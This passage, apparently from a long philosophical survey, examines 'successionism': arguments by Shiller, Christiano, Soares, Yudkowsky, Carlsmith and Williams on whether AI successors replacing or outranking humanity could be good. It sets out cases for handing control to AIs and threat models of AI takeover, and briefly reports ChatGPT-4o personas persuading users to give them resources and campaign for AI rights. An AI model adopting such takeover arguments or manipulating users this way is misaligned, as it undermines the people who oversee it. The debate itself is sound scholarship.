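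Shiller also relies on the principle that we ought to make future lives much better when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. Most of us think it would be wrong to make ourselves slightly richer by ruining the climate for later generations, even if our choices also determine which people are born. Shiller argues that if we accept this, we should accept his principle too. Saying that harming is worse than failing to help does not easily avoid this conclusion. If our choice determines who will exist, it makes nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been, so the rule against harm must be a rule against choosing a worse-off population. It is hard to accept such a rule while denying that we have reason to choose a better-off one.

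Human lives use a lot of land, energy and materials, which could support artificial beings with much better lives. Shiller concludes that once we can create such beings, the good and decent thing would be to let humanity die out and leave the resources to them. He rules out force and mass suicide. People would have fewer children, or none, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He doesn't claim we would be obliged to do this, and he thinks a right to reproductive autonomy may permit people to keep having children.

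Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfections give life its depth. He finds it very unlikely that humans happen to have exactly the right amount of misery, and says designers could include whatever imperfections are good for their creations. The second is that we should improve humans instead, but he expects starting from scratch to be easier. The third is that the human species is valuable for its contribution to diversity. He replies that artificial beings could vary far more than we do, and that a token human population could remain in small communities.

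The last concession matters when the argument is applied to space instead of Earth. Shiller's case for extinction depends on humans and artificial beings competing for one planet's resources. If the artificial beings had a galaxy, they would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth to humans.

Shiller's argument also doesn't support AI-directed expansion. Humans would choose the successors' traits and step aside voluntarily once they knew the new lives would be better. That future is close to human-directed expansion, even if it ends with no humans in it. It would contain many more happy beings than the present world, but only because humans had cared enough to design them that way. With an unaligned AI, humans would have no assurance that the new lives would be better. Shiller allows that skeptics may read the paper as a reductio, an argument whose unacceptable conclusion shows that one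 of its premises is false. Someone who denies that machines can be conscious could reject the argument on that ground without being biased towards humans.

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that we should do so partly because it could make our own lives more meaningful. One of his grounds is that our lives gain meaning from a "collective afterlife", a set of human-like lives that continue after we die. This reason weakens as the successors become less like us, so it too supports creating only some of them.

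### Why the idea might spread whether or not it is true

Kulveit thinks that successionism is false and dangerous, but his 2025 essay mainly explains why it is likely to spread. People who build AI generally want to see themselves as good, yet many know the arguments that their work could end in catastrophe. They may also grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, and want to be on the winning side of history. A story in which AI's replacement of humanity is noble or inevitable would relieve all of this discomfort. Parts of such a story are already circulating, including contempt for humans as "dumb apes", a phrase he quotes from Faggella, and the idea that AIs are our children.

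One reader objected that explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it is false. Kulveit acknowledges this, and sets the truth of the claims aside for most of the essay. The method also applies to the opposite view. Shiller suspects that people reject replacement because creatures attached to their own existence are biased in favour of their own kind. If both explanations are correct, each side has a reason to check its own arguments more carefully, but neither explanation shows which side is right.

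Kulveit's direct objections are stronger. He points out that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could probably get their way only by force or trickery. He adds that humans are far from the limits of their wisdom, and that a later, wiser humanity would be much better placed to decide whether to hand over to AIs. He also accuses successionists of a "motte-and-bailey" argument. When challenged, they defend the modest claim that some form of succession may one day happen and even be desirable, but afterwards they return to the bolder claim that whatever succession happens if we don't prevent it is good.

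The accusation seems fair for people who conclude from "AIs could flourish" that we should stop worrying about takeover, but it doesn't apply to someone who claims only that AIs could flourish. In a debate about *Alignment and Succession*, for instance, one commenter mentioned replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, a language model, as a form of successionism that doesn't try to maximise any single quantity. Most people would hate this idea, but it at least concerns a specific AI whose character people can examine.

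### Christiano's gamble

Paul Christiano worked out the conditional version of this view in 2018. He imagined human-built AIs spreading through the universe and achieving their goals, and saw two different reasons this could be good. The AIs might be aligned, and so achieve our goals too, or they might be unaligned but flourish on their own terms in a way we could be happy about. He spends most of his time on the first possibility and treats the second as a plausible Plan B.

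An AI is a *good successor*, in his definition, if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. For someone who goes by expected value, a good successor must meet this condition:

value of successor's future > 0.9 × value of aligned future + 0.1 × value of extinction

If extinction is worth zero, the successor's future must be worth more than 90% of the aligned one. That is a much higher standard than having some happiness in it or being better than nothing.

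Christiano guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AIs recovers about 25% of the expected value lost by building an unaligned AI instead of an aligned one. He was very unsure, and said that more thought could move the number to 0% or above 90%. Suppose an aligned future is worth 100 and an unaligned one would be worth nothing apart from this flourishing. The average unaligned AI is then worth 25, far short of the 90 that a good successor needs. Handing over to an average unaligned AI would be reasonable only if the alternative carried more than a 75% risk of extinction.

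An average of 25 could come from very different mixes of unaligned AIs. About 28% of them could be worth 90 and the rest nothing, or all of them could be worth about 25. Choosing carefully among them would help a lot in the first case and not at all in the second, so the two cases call for different plans. At the top of Christiano's range, even a typical unaligned AI would pass his test, and most of the long-run case against takeover would disappear.

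The 10% figure is only a convenient threshold. People facing a 50% risk of extinction would have reason to accept a successor worth a little more than half as much as an aligned AI, even though it would fail Christiano's test. So whether an AI is a good successor is a separate question from whether we should hand over to it in an emergency.

### Children, corporations and sympathy

Christiano warns against confusing whether an AI has preferences we would be glad to see satisfied with whether it is a moral patient, a being whose interests count for its own sake. An AI could suffer terribly and still want to cover the galaxy with paperclips. We would then owe it decent treatment but have little reason to give it the galaxy. An AI that felt nothing, on the other hand, might work to fill the universe with happy creatures. Christiano thinks that the AI's preferences matter most for the long-run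 future, because they determine what happens in the rest of the universe. Sutton's complaint about slavery concerns how we treat AIs, so it could be entirely correct without showing that any of them would be a good successor.

Christiano suspects that people who expect to be happy with whatever AIs choose are usually thinking of children. He says we could just as accurately compare AIs with corporations. Instead of our automated children spreading through the universe and making some strange kind of art, we could imagine an automated PepsiCo maximising some strange kind of profit. That might have moral value, but it isn't obvious that it would. He says neither comparison is remotely accurate, and his point is that an analogy cannot settle the matter. This is a problem for Moravec and Hanson, who rely heavily on the comparison with children. On the other side, Barnett argues in *Analyzing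 the moral value of unaligned AIs* that many people's pessimism comes from a stereotype, usually an AI that wants only paperclips.

One reader of Christiano's argument came closer to the unconditional version than any of the well-known successionists. He thought that an AI that turned everything into paperclips would not be so bad, because human civilisation would have left a permanent mark on the universe. He still preferred a universe of conscious beings having fun, but suspected that his distant descendants' values would seem almost as ridiculous to him as the paperclips. Christiano replied that they disagreed largely about quantity. If paperclips are halfway between extinction and flourishing, preventing them is still nearly as important as preventing extinction. The reader pointed out that paperclips are a pretty good result if they are 99% of the way to flourishing, but hardly anyone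 would rate them that highly.

Christiano also worries that AIs will win our sympathy without deserving control. Developers can train an AI to be as appealing as possible. An AI with the goals of an automated PepsiCo might then seem more human than humans do, and anyone who questioned its moral worth would look like a monster. This would make it harder to identify the AIs that merited our trust. In 2025 Kulveit argued that something like this had already begun, with some personas of ChatGPT-4o persuading users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. Christiano acknowledges that humans can also be terrible to creatures that do deserve sympathy. To address both dangers, he proposes investigating what the AIs are actually like and treating them compassionately while we remain unsure.

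### The golden rule and the simulated civilisation

Christiano thinks that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors, mainly because of the golden rule. He wants to help people who can never repay him because he would want the same from them if their situations were reversed. He feels similarly about aliens, and would be reluctant for Earth to cheat the people of Alpha Centauri, a neighbouring star system. An unaligned AI may be in a similar position, since we start with all the power only because we got here first. If aligning AI is very difficult, a good cosmic citizen might rather hand over control to a decent alien mind than risk extinction or an AI whose conduct nobody would be happy with.

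He would find this argument extremely compelling if the AI came from the same distribution of possible civilisations as we do, so that we had no reason to think it better or worse than ourselves. A language model or a trading program clearly doesn't meet that condition, so he describes an AI that might, while admitting that the idea is implausible and "completely insane".

In one thought experiment, we simulate an Earth-like planet and keep restarting it until evolution produces an intelligent species with a civilisation. Shortly before that civilisation reaches our level, we show its members the real world and give them control of it. Because they live in computers, they might think a thousand times faster than we do and would have little to fear from ecological disaster. They would probably also find alignment easier than we do, because the AIs they built would not think much faster than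 they did.

Suppose that 100 civilisations each face a 10% risk of extinction from building AI. If they all take the risk, about 90 survive. If each instead hands its world to a simulated civilisation, all 100 worlds are inhabited. Each civilisation gives up its home and, in effect, gets a new one inside some alien simulation. From behind a veil of ignorance about which civilisation is yours, this exchange looks much better than taking the risk.

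Selfish civilisations could ruin the arrangement by accepting other people's worlds and keeping their own. Christiano proposes testing the simulated people first and letting them out only if they would have made the same offer to somebody else. If one civilisation in ten passes, we would have to run about ten simulations to find a successor. We would not need to simulate each one up to its decision, because we could learn a lot from the behaviour of smaller groups. He suggests that someone could predict what modern humans would do without simulating a population of more than 100,000.

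We even have a selfish reason to make the offer, because we can't be sure we aren't simulated ourselves. Generosity may leave us worse off if we are in the outside world, but it is our way out if we are in a simulation and somebody is testing our kindness. This reasoning assumes that the testers can tell real kindness from a good performance.

Readers raised serious difficulties with the test. The simulated people must be careful about whom they trust as well as willing to give up control, because a civilisation that gives control to anyone who asks is no safer than one chosen at random. We must also judge how careful they are without running the whole chain of further simulations. One reader thought predicting an alien society this well might be about as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano replied that anyone able to rerun evolution could observe the aliens under many different conditions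 and even recruit some of them to help.

Christiano acknowledges that nobody is likely to build an AI this way, but his example shows that someone can regard "human" and "good enough to inherit the universe" as different categories and still set a demanding standard. If you would accept the simulated people, you have to explain which facts about them matter. It presumably doesn't matter if their planet is 10% smaller than ours, but it may matter a great deal whether they evolved as social creatures that had to live with one another, which AIs trained by companies did not.

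### Whether a good successor is just an aligned AI

Some readers suspected that Christiano's argument tacitly relied on alignment. They objected that we would trust the simulated people only because we expect them to care about some of the same things we do. On this view, a supposedly unaligned AI is morally valuable if and only if it is in fact aligned, whether by design or by luck.

Christiano uses "aligned" more narrowly than this, to mean that an AI is *trying* to do what someone wants. An AI that buys you apples because it wrongly believes you like them is aligned. An AI that buys oranges for its own reasons is unaligned, even if oranges are your favourite. A good successor resembles the second AI. It does things we would be glad about, but not because we want them, and it wouldn't stop if we changed our minds.

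We can't call a successor good without using some values of our own, as the objection says, but this is true of every moral judgement and doesn't make the two kinds of AI the same. Researchers who fail to make an AI follow human wishes might still be able to make one with decent aims, and the two problems could differ greatly in difficulty. A good successor falls between human-directed and AI-directed expansion as usually defined, because nobody chose its exact goals but people might endorse them on reflection. A person who would accept such an AI and reject a worse one is not judging by species.

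### Why Christiano still prefers aligned AI

Even if we could build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, Christiano thinks we should strongly prefer an aligned one, because it would let us study possible successors for as long as we need and hand over control later if we find a good one. Once we had handed over control, we couldn't take it back. On Bostrom's figures, we would lose relatively little by waiting.

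The option is valuable even when the successor looks better on average. Let an aligned future in which humans keep control be worth 100, and suppose that a proposed successor has an even chance of being worth 160 or 60:

hand over now: ½ × 160 + ½ × 60 = 110

align first, then hand over only if the successor is better: ½ × 160 + ½ × 100 = 130

The second plan does better because it avoids the bad successor. This is also a reply to the charge of parochialism, since the people who wait may well fill the universe with minds quite unlike their own. Christiano expects wiser humans would want an enormous variety of good experiences. He says both sides can want a universe full of morally valuable AIs and disagree only about whether to choose those AIs now or after more reflection.

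The calculation assumes that people will use the option well. Suppose there is only a probability *r* that they would recognise the better successor and give up power to it. Waiting is then worth 100 + 30*r*, which beats the immediate handover only if *r* is more than one third. Rulers rarely give up power just because someone else would use it better, so this condition isn't easy to meet. If humans with aligned AI would probably entrench their own prejudices, as Barnett fears, option value is a much weaker reason to keep them in charge.

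Forethought, a research organisation, similarly argues for an eventual handover to AIs that pursue the good. It expects the future to be far from ideal by default, so a handover would only have to improve on that future, not on the best one humans could create. It also suggests a compromise in which present human values govern the region of space around us while AIs devote distant regions to whatever is most valuable. People who care mainly about humanity's survival would lose very little, since nearly all of the reachable universe is distant. But someone would still have to check that the AIs pursue the good before letting them leave.

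## The reply from cosmopolitan values

Christiano would hand the universe to some AIs and refuse it to others, depending on what they would do with it. Nate Soares has a similar attitude but is much more pessimistic. In 2023 he wrote that he would count it as a win if strange artificial or alien minds filled the future and had fun in ways he might struggle to understand. He fears that AIs will instead create a bleak future in which nobody enjoys anything. He objects to AI takeover because of what the future would contain, and he denies being a "carbon chauvinist".

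Soares distinguishes narrow human tastes from inclusive human wishes. For example, he prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate and doesn't care whether an AI agrees. But he also wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and alien minds to feel alien satisfaction when they get what they want. He thinks he and his critics misunderstand each other. They think he is demanding that AIs like vanilla, while he thinks they are assuming that AIs will automatically share the inclusive wish. People can be fond of an ant queen and hope she gets what she wants, but their goodwill doesn't make her fond of them. Soares says that if we want an AI to have the inclusive wish, we have to find out how to instill it.

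He illustrated this with a parable, which he and Yudkowsky reprinted in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the parable, some AI engineers who value complexity reassure one another that an AI's values will be complex. The AI then kills everyone, tears apart the stars of young alien civilisations, and builds galaxies full of puppet shows in which no two speeches are alike. The result is as complex as the engineers hoped, but the AI has long since dismantled itself, so nobody is there to appreciate it.

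Yudkowsky's *Cosmopolitan value* (last edited in 2017) traces the cosmopolitan outlook to a lesson from history. People have often met strangers, found their ways repugnant or confusing, and later learned that the strangers had good things of their own. Those who have learned this lesson tend to suspect that anyone unwilling to let AIs go their own way hasn't learned it. Yudkowsky replies that he and others who work on alignment grew up on the same science fiction and would be fine with a weird galaxy of non-organic beings who appreciated their daily lives. They don't expect a paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, to create such a galaxy. He thinks the two sides agree about whose lives matter but disagree about what such an AI would do.

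Yudkowsky and Soares welcome alien goals but object to most of the goals an AI might have. They argue that most possible minds are not themselves cosmopolitan, and that such a mind with absolute power would probably use its region of the universe in a way that left no room for anyone else. They call this a "cosmic paradox of tolerance". They can imagine a diverse civilisation one day choosing to create a few minds that care nothing for variety or sentience, with safeguards in place. They also reject a future locked into the values of 21st-century humans, replying to a reader who worried that a perfectly aligned AI would freeze today's values, which surely differ from those of 10,000 years ago.

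### Passing the swap test

In the first swap, the rulers of a flourishing galaxy change while the lives in it stay the same. Soares has no reason to mind, given his stated values. A contributor to a discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* quotes him saying "it shouldn't matter who does the job", because the aim isn't to make one person dictator or cover the universe with a particular flag. In the second swap, humans stay in charge but build the empty puppet shows themselves. He would presumably find that future as desolate as the AI's.

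In *Should The Future Be Human*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander sets out conditions for accepting AI successors. He would consider a future permanently without consciousness perhaps a total loss, and he would be more willing to accept AIs that were clearly distinct individuals. An AI could meet both conditions, and a human-run future could fail them.

So a preference for human-directed expansion need not be speciesist. But cosmopolitans have a reason to hold it only if AI futures would lack what they value, and good intentions towards aliens are no evidence of that. Yudkowsky claims that agents with *random* goals would achieve almost none of the available value, even on a very broad-minded view of value. Barnett can accept this but deny that AIs trained on human writing will have random goals. In *Losing the Future*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a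 superintelligence has significantly less than a 50% chance of caring about consciousness and an even lower chance of caring about happy experiences, though they say they wouldn't be shocked to be wrong.

Christiano suspected that the word "cosmopolitan" also obscured a disagreement about values. In an exchange with Soares, mostly about whether AIs would be slightly kind to humans, he said that Hanson and Sutton would not recognise their views in Soares's account of his opponents. As Christiano understands their view, humans would be better off getting their way, but the golden rule counts against keeping AIs as servants forever to ensure this.

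A cosmopolitan may want every mind to flourish, or may want to respect what other agents want because they want it. These attitudes usually support the same choices, but they can differ when an agent wants something worthless. Respect for a peaceful paperclip-lover's wishes gives us a reason to let it make paperclips, whereas wanting minds to flourish gives us a reason only if making them improves its life.

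### Whether the parochialism has only moved up a level

One reader shared Soares's hopes for the future but thought they might be the same kind of thing as a taste for chocolate or vanilla, just "a few degrees more meta". If one species of ape happens to want universal flourishing, spreading that wish across the galaxy might be like spreading a taste for vanilla. Soares accepts the premise, saying that inclusive values aren't universally compelling and are "still our values".

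A defender can answer that anyone who calls an AI-run universe just as good as a human one is also using a standard that came from a human brain. The essay *your terminal values are complex and not objective* makes the similar point that choosing a grand compromise between everyone's values is itself a choice based on values. Saying that all desires are equally valid doesn't help either. As a contributor to the debate about *Alignment and Succession* pointed out, if everyone simply pursues their own desires, AI researchers will build powerful AI because they want to, and the AI will take the universe because it wants to.

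This answer shows that nobody can avoid having a standpoint, but it doesn't show that all standpoints are equally good, since a racist has one too. The defender therefore also needs the earlier point about the North American who objects to torture. Where a value comes from doesn't determine whom it covers, so a wish that began in one species can be about every mind.

Whether such a wish is parochial depends on whether an outsider could have reason to accept it. Suppose an alien species loves an art form that humans find unbearable. It would have good reason to want cosmopolitans in charge of the galaxy, because they would want it to keep its art. A mind that wanted only titanium cubes would have much less reason, as Soares admits. An engineer in his parable points out that humans would look monomaniacal to such a mind, since they would keep filling galaxies with happy civilisations and never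 spare one for cubes. So cosmopolitan values are acceptable to a great many outsiders, but not to all. The difference from ice cream is very large, though the reader was right that it is one of degree.

The charge of parochialism has more force against particular accounts of flourishing. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't much care whether our descendants have two eyes or five, but want them to be people who care about one another and live full, varied lives. They think it would be a tragedy to cover the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much of it as possible forever. A utilitarian who thinks only pleasure matters would call that the best future available. The utilitarian may be wrong, but it is fair to ask whether Yudkowsky and Soares's dislike of repetition reflects something true about value or just how easily humans get bored.

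### Whether a sufficiently intelligent AI would find the moral truth

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If they are right, we may not need to put good values into an AI, because it could discover them for itself. One defender of this view argues that the AIs people fear most would quickly become generally intelligent. He doubts that such an AI would get better at achieving its goals without also getting better at choosing them. It would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and that suffering is bad. On this view, AI-directed expansion might go better than human expansion, because humans are slower to understand things.

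The usual reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom compares it with David Hume's view that a belief about what is good can't move anyone to act without some desire. The paper *General purpose intelligence* defends the thesis against the instinctive thought that a smart AI "would figure out the right morality". *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* sets aside the word "intelligence" and describes a machine that examines every available action and mechanically picks the one that produces the most paperclips. With enough computing power the machine would be formidable, but nothing in this procedure would make it consider whether paperclips were worth having.

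Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives a more careful version of the argument. Suppose aliens offered you a fortune to make paperclips. You could apply all your intelligence to the job without caring about paperclips. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same methods, so it should be able to do at least as well. Such an agent can notice that others find its goal pointless and still keep the goal. If it could keep wanting paperclips only by being too unreflective to notice that they were pointless, the thesis would fail, because that defect might limit its intelligence.

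The difference between knowing a value and holding it matters here too. The fact that people will die doesn't stop a cruise missile from detonating, and *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* asks whether it would stop an "ultra-smart bomb".

A realist can insist that a fully rational agent would care about the moral truth. This may be right about full rationality, but an AI doesn't need to be fully rational in this sense to outplan humanity and settle the galaxy. The realist's hope also requires several things to be true together. Suppose someone is 90% sure that there are moral truths, 90% sure that an advanced AI would find them if there are, and 30% sure that finding them would change what it wants:

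0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 24%

Even for a confident moral realist, that leaves a 76% chance that moral truth would not make the AI's future good. If moral truth is easy for intelligent minds to find, humans advised by advanced AIs could find it too, so finding it isn't a special advantage of AI rule.

However, people often use the orthogonality thesis to argue for more than it supports. It implies that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but has no bearing on whether anyone will build one. It therefore contradicts the claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent *must* be good, but is compatible with Barnett's claim that the AIs companies actually train will pick up decent values from us.

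### Why trust values that evolution shaped?

Evolution shaped human values, and it rewarded reproduction rather than moral insight. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the worry with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any justification for it. Proponents of evolutionary debunking arguments claim that natural selection is like the pill, because it strongly influenced some of our values and doesn't track moral truth.

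Some of these arguments target particular values, and they tend to help the cosmopolitan. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who think that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial benevolence. This is plausible because selection favours creatures that look after themselves and their kin, so it doesn't obviously explain the belief that a distant stranger's good matters as much as one's own. François Jaquet argues that our speciesist attitudes are unjustified because they stem from tribalism. Dale and Saad also consider a possible bias against digital minds. If we have it only because of who our ancestors could cooperate with, it gives us no good reason to ignore the preferences of digital minds.

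A more ambitious version of this argument challenges all our values. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that if moral truths are independent of our attitudes, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for natural selection to have led us to them. This threatens the cosmopolitan, but it doesn't help the critics, who rely on the moral claim that species is irrelevant in itself. If all our values are suspect, so is that claim. The argument also gives us no reason to prefer an AI's values, because the process that trains an AI doesn't select for moral truth either.

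Soares can avoid the problem more directly, because he claims only that we care about these things, not that evolution led us to an objective truth. People don't give up good manners when they learn that a different history would have produced different ones. Dale and Saad warn that views of this kind aren't completely safe from the problem, because people's attitudes can change when they learn where those attitudes came from. Suppose someone thinks it is always wrong to waste food, but would change her mind if she understood why humans evolved to feel that way. If what is right for her depends on what she would think after full reflection, the evolutionary facts count against her belief. They could count against the wish that every mind should flourish in the same way.

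Dale and Saad also describe how this kind of reasoning could mislead an AI. If developers train it to discard speciesism because speciesism comes from tribal instincts, it might also discard the belief that friends and family matter. They therefore want AIs to err on the side of changing their values too little, so long as people can correct them later. A mistaken change by a powerful AI could be catastrophic, while a late change often does less damage. The same asymmetry is a reason for humans not to hand over the universe based on an argument that their values are unreliable.

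### Whether the same reasoning turns against other humans

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that AI-directed expansion could be a disaster, but in his essay *An even deeper atheism* he worries about where the usual reasoning leads. Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile. If we lost just one part of it, such as our dislike of boredom, powerful minds might create a future worth almost nothing. Carlsmith reconstructs the best general argument he knows for this:

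1. Let U be what is really valuable and V a slightly wrong version of it. In familiar situations, whatever scores highly on V usually scores highly on U.
2. An extremely powerful agent that wants V searches far beyond familiar situations for whatever has the most V.
3. The correlation between U and V breaks down in that larger space.
4. So the thing with the most V is likely to have about as much U as a random arrangement of matter, which is very little.

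Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, since it needs a much better account of when the correlation breaks down. But he points out that it applies to humans as well as AIs, because any human whose values differ slightly from yours also wants what you would see as a slightly wrong version of U. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, agree about most everyday choices with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. With unlimited power, though, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it. Some of Carlsmith's friends would happily live in machines that gave them perfect experiences with no contact with reality. Yudkowsky has said that this would destroy the future's value, so those friends seem to be paperclip maximisers by his standards.

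One hope is that humans would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Without it, the reasoning tends towards trusting only yourself, and perhaps not even yourself next year, since reading a book might slightly change your values. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts that conclusion. Yudkowsky thinks a great many humans would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser would.

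In Shah's toy model, your values get a thousandth of the weight under human rule and a millionth under unaligned AI rule. If value is so fragile that you would get nothing from the other 999 human value systems, then human rule loses 99.9% of the value you could have hoped for, and AI rule loses 99.9999%. You would have nearly as much reason to fear your neighbours as to fear AIs. If you would be pleased with what most of the other 999 would do, value isn't so fragile, and some AIs might please you too. A cosmopolitan who trusts humans in general and no AIs needs evidence about how the two groups differ, because the fragility of value doesn't by itself justify trusting one over the other.

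Defenders can say that most human conflicts will matter less in space. In the discussion where Soares's remark about "the job" appears, the contributor argues that people's less moral preferences are mostly about their own lives, and that the universe has room for everyone to live as they like with most of it left over for better purposes. Carlsmith allows that limited resources may be enough to satisfy selfish desires, but asks why we couldn't build AIs whose desires can be satisfied in the same way.

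Carlsmith suggests that we think more about the balance of power. Humans have never shared one set of values, and they can live together partly because laws and rivals stop any one person from controlling everything. A reader of the essay added that if every powerful newcomer with different values made us worse off, ordinary population growth would be bad for us, which he doubted. The reader conceded that AIs might be warlike or unite against humans. Carlsmith agrees that a balance of power isn't enough, since a galaxy shared by rival makers of staples and thumbtacks is only a little better than one full of paperclips.

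### What we owe to agents who want something else

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith asks how a decent person should treat someone whose goals seem worthless. He imagines a growing sect of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their own money filling their garages with paperclips. Liberal societies leave people alone to collect stamps or watch bad television, and he thinks they should leave this sect alone too. He then supposes that its members are so productive that they honestly acquire most of the world's wealth. Everyone else is safe and richer than people are today, but nearly all the resources of the future will go into paperclips.

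Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But he compares it to two countries racing to settle empty land rather than to an invasion, because nobody has attacked anyone and distant galaxies don't belong to us. We may compete hard, but we have much less justification for using violence than we would against a group trying to kill us. The case is also a swap test, because the sect is human and conscious, yet the loss of the galaxies looks just as large. Carlsmith concludes that AI risk is fundamentally about agents with different values competing for power, rather than about humans against AIs.

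This challenges one of Yudkowsky's own proposals. He suggested that people who could fully control an extremely advanced AI should have it carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what living humans would want if they knew more and thought better, so far as they would agree. He included all of humanity, not just the programmers, partly out of fairness. Carlsmith thinks the same reasons would support including AIs that were moral patients and already shared the world with us. Excluding them because they aren't human would be speciesist, and excluding them because their values would make the future worse by our standards would be a reason to exclude many humans too.

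A defender can say that AIs would still benefit, because most humans would want them to do well. But AIs would have no say in the plan, and someone who regarded other humans that way would not be treating them as equals. Still, there has to be a limit on whose wishes count equally, since hardly anyone wants a mollusc's to count as much as a person's. Yudkowsky's main advice in 2008 was to avoid creating AIs with moral status and different values until we were much better prepared. Carlsmith agrees but doubts that people will follow this advice.

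Carlsmith doesn't think that respect for other agents is enough to make a future good. A civilisation could obey every law and protect all property while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared from it. These things will last only if some of the agents who care about them have enough power to preserve them. A cosmopolitan therefore has good reason to want such agents, human or AI, to have a secure share of the universe. To justify keeping AIs out of the rest, she would have to show that their use of it would be bad enough to outweigh their claim to a say in the decision.

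## The view that preferring humans needs no impartial defence

Soares answers the charge of bias by denying that he favours humans as such. Bernard Williams thought that most of us do, and that there is nothing wrong with it. In *The Human Prejudice* he argues that "it's a human being" can be a reason by itself, and that critics who demand a deeper reason are asking for something nobody could supply. He was writing about animals and imaginary aliens, not AI. But if he is right, people might be entitled to prefer human-directed expansion without first forecasting what either future would contain.

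### Important to whom?

Williams argues that putting humans first doesn't require believing that they matter more in the grand scheme of things, though some critics think it does. That belief made sense in the Renaissance, when almost everyone thought God took a special interest in mankind, but Williams denies that the universe has a point of view from which anything could matter. In his view, humans are simply more important *to us*. He also dismisses the gloomy thought that we are insignificant because space is so vast. It assumes that our activities have failed a test of cosmic significance, and he thinks there is no such test.

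Other critics say that without a further reason the preference is a prejudice like racism or sexism. Williams replies that few racists or sexists thought "he's black" or "she's a woman" was a reason in itself. To justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character that helped to sustain the system. Concern for humans doesn't seem to rest on such claims. If we hear that humans are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking what they can do. It is also hard to see how pointing to language and culture, which other animals mostly lack, would justify using insecticide, since insects are astonishing too.

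Williams admits that this difference doesn't prove that the preference is innocent. Julian Savulescu objected that racists could treat race as a basic reason, just as most of us treat humanity. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams on the grounds that he was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that a contingent fact about people can still be a deep one. Savulescu's objection seems stronger. We would still condemn a society that treated "he's white" as a basic reason, so a reason isn't acceptable just because it is basic.

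Williams's argument is stronger when he challenges his critics' own criteria. Singer thinks that killing a person is usually worse than killing an animal because persons are rational and self-aware. Williams asks why those properties should count if being human does not. If they count because we value them, then being human counts too, since we also value humanity. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, the argument again depends on cosmic importance.

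However, a critic can also speak from a human point of view. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university teaching notes, points out that "humans are not more important" is as much a human judgement as "humans are more important". Neither judgement depends on the universe having values of its own. Williams therefore puts his preference on the same footing as Singer's concern for suffering, but he doesn't give anyone who lacks the preference a reason to adopt it.

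Williams also attacks the idea of an ideal observer, an imaginary figure whom utilitarians use to explain impartiality. The observer knows about all the suffering in the world and takes it all on equally. Williams thinks that doing this for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone guided by it would destroy the planet. Singer replied in 2009 that he had never thought only suffering counted, and that an observer who also took account of pleasure would have to be extremely pessimistic to want to destroy the planet. Grau answers that a sane and decent observer would be too tormented for the pleasures to be much consolation. That may be true, but how much a mind could bear doesn't settle how much the pleasures are worth. Impartiality also doesn't require taking on everyone's suffering, since a doctor can share out hospital beds fairly without feeling every patient's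 pain.

### The benevolent invaders

Williams then imagines aliens who land on Earth and can argue with us. If they want to eat us, we defend ourselves, and it would be crazy to debate their rights. He finds it harder to say what we should do about aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence leads to instability, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity".

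He compares the resisters to Basque separatists. Loyalty to one's people is an ethical concept, even though "Basque" is not, and he thinks loyalty to one's species is an ethical concept of the same kind. We already use the concept of loyalty to our species whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We have never had to spell it out because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

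Finally, Williams supposes that the wise aliens conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us altogether. People who collaborated on principle might have to agree, because any reluctance could be just another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

Singer replies, in a line Grau quotes, "I'm on the side that does what is right". He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could find no other way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if that were the case, he says, we should reject the instinct to back our own species, as we should reject "my country, right or wrong". Savulescu says instead that self-interest can justify resistance. Grau points out that this does not answer the question, which was whether an impartial moralist could *morally* justify resisting.

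Singer and Williams are unlikely to persuade each other, but there are many positions between theirs. Someone can think loyalty to humanity has real weight without thinking it outweighs everything, as many people do about loyalty to a country.

Two details of Williams's argument limit how far it supports human expansion. He notices that many people approve of group loyalty in subordinate groups but distrust it in dominant ones. Humans would be a subordinate group if they were resisting a takeover, but not if they were claiming every galaxy for their own kind. He also considers a non-aggression pact under which humans and aliens live far apart and humans keep their peculiarities. If AIs left the solar system to us and settled everything else, his resisters would have most of what they were fighting for.

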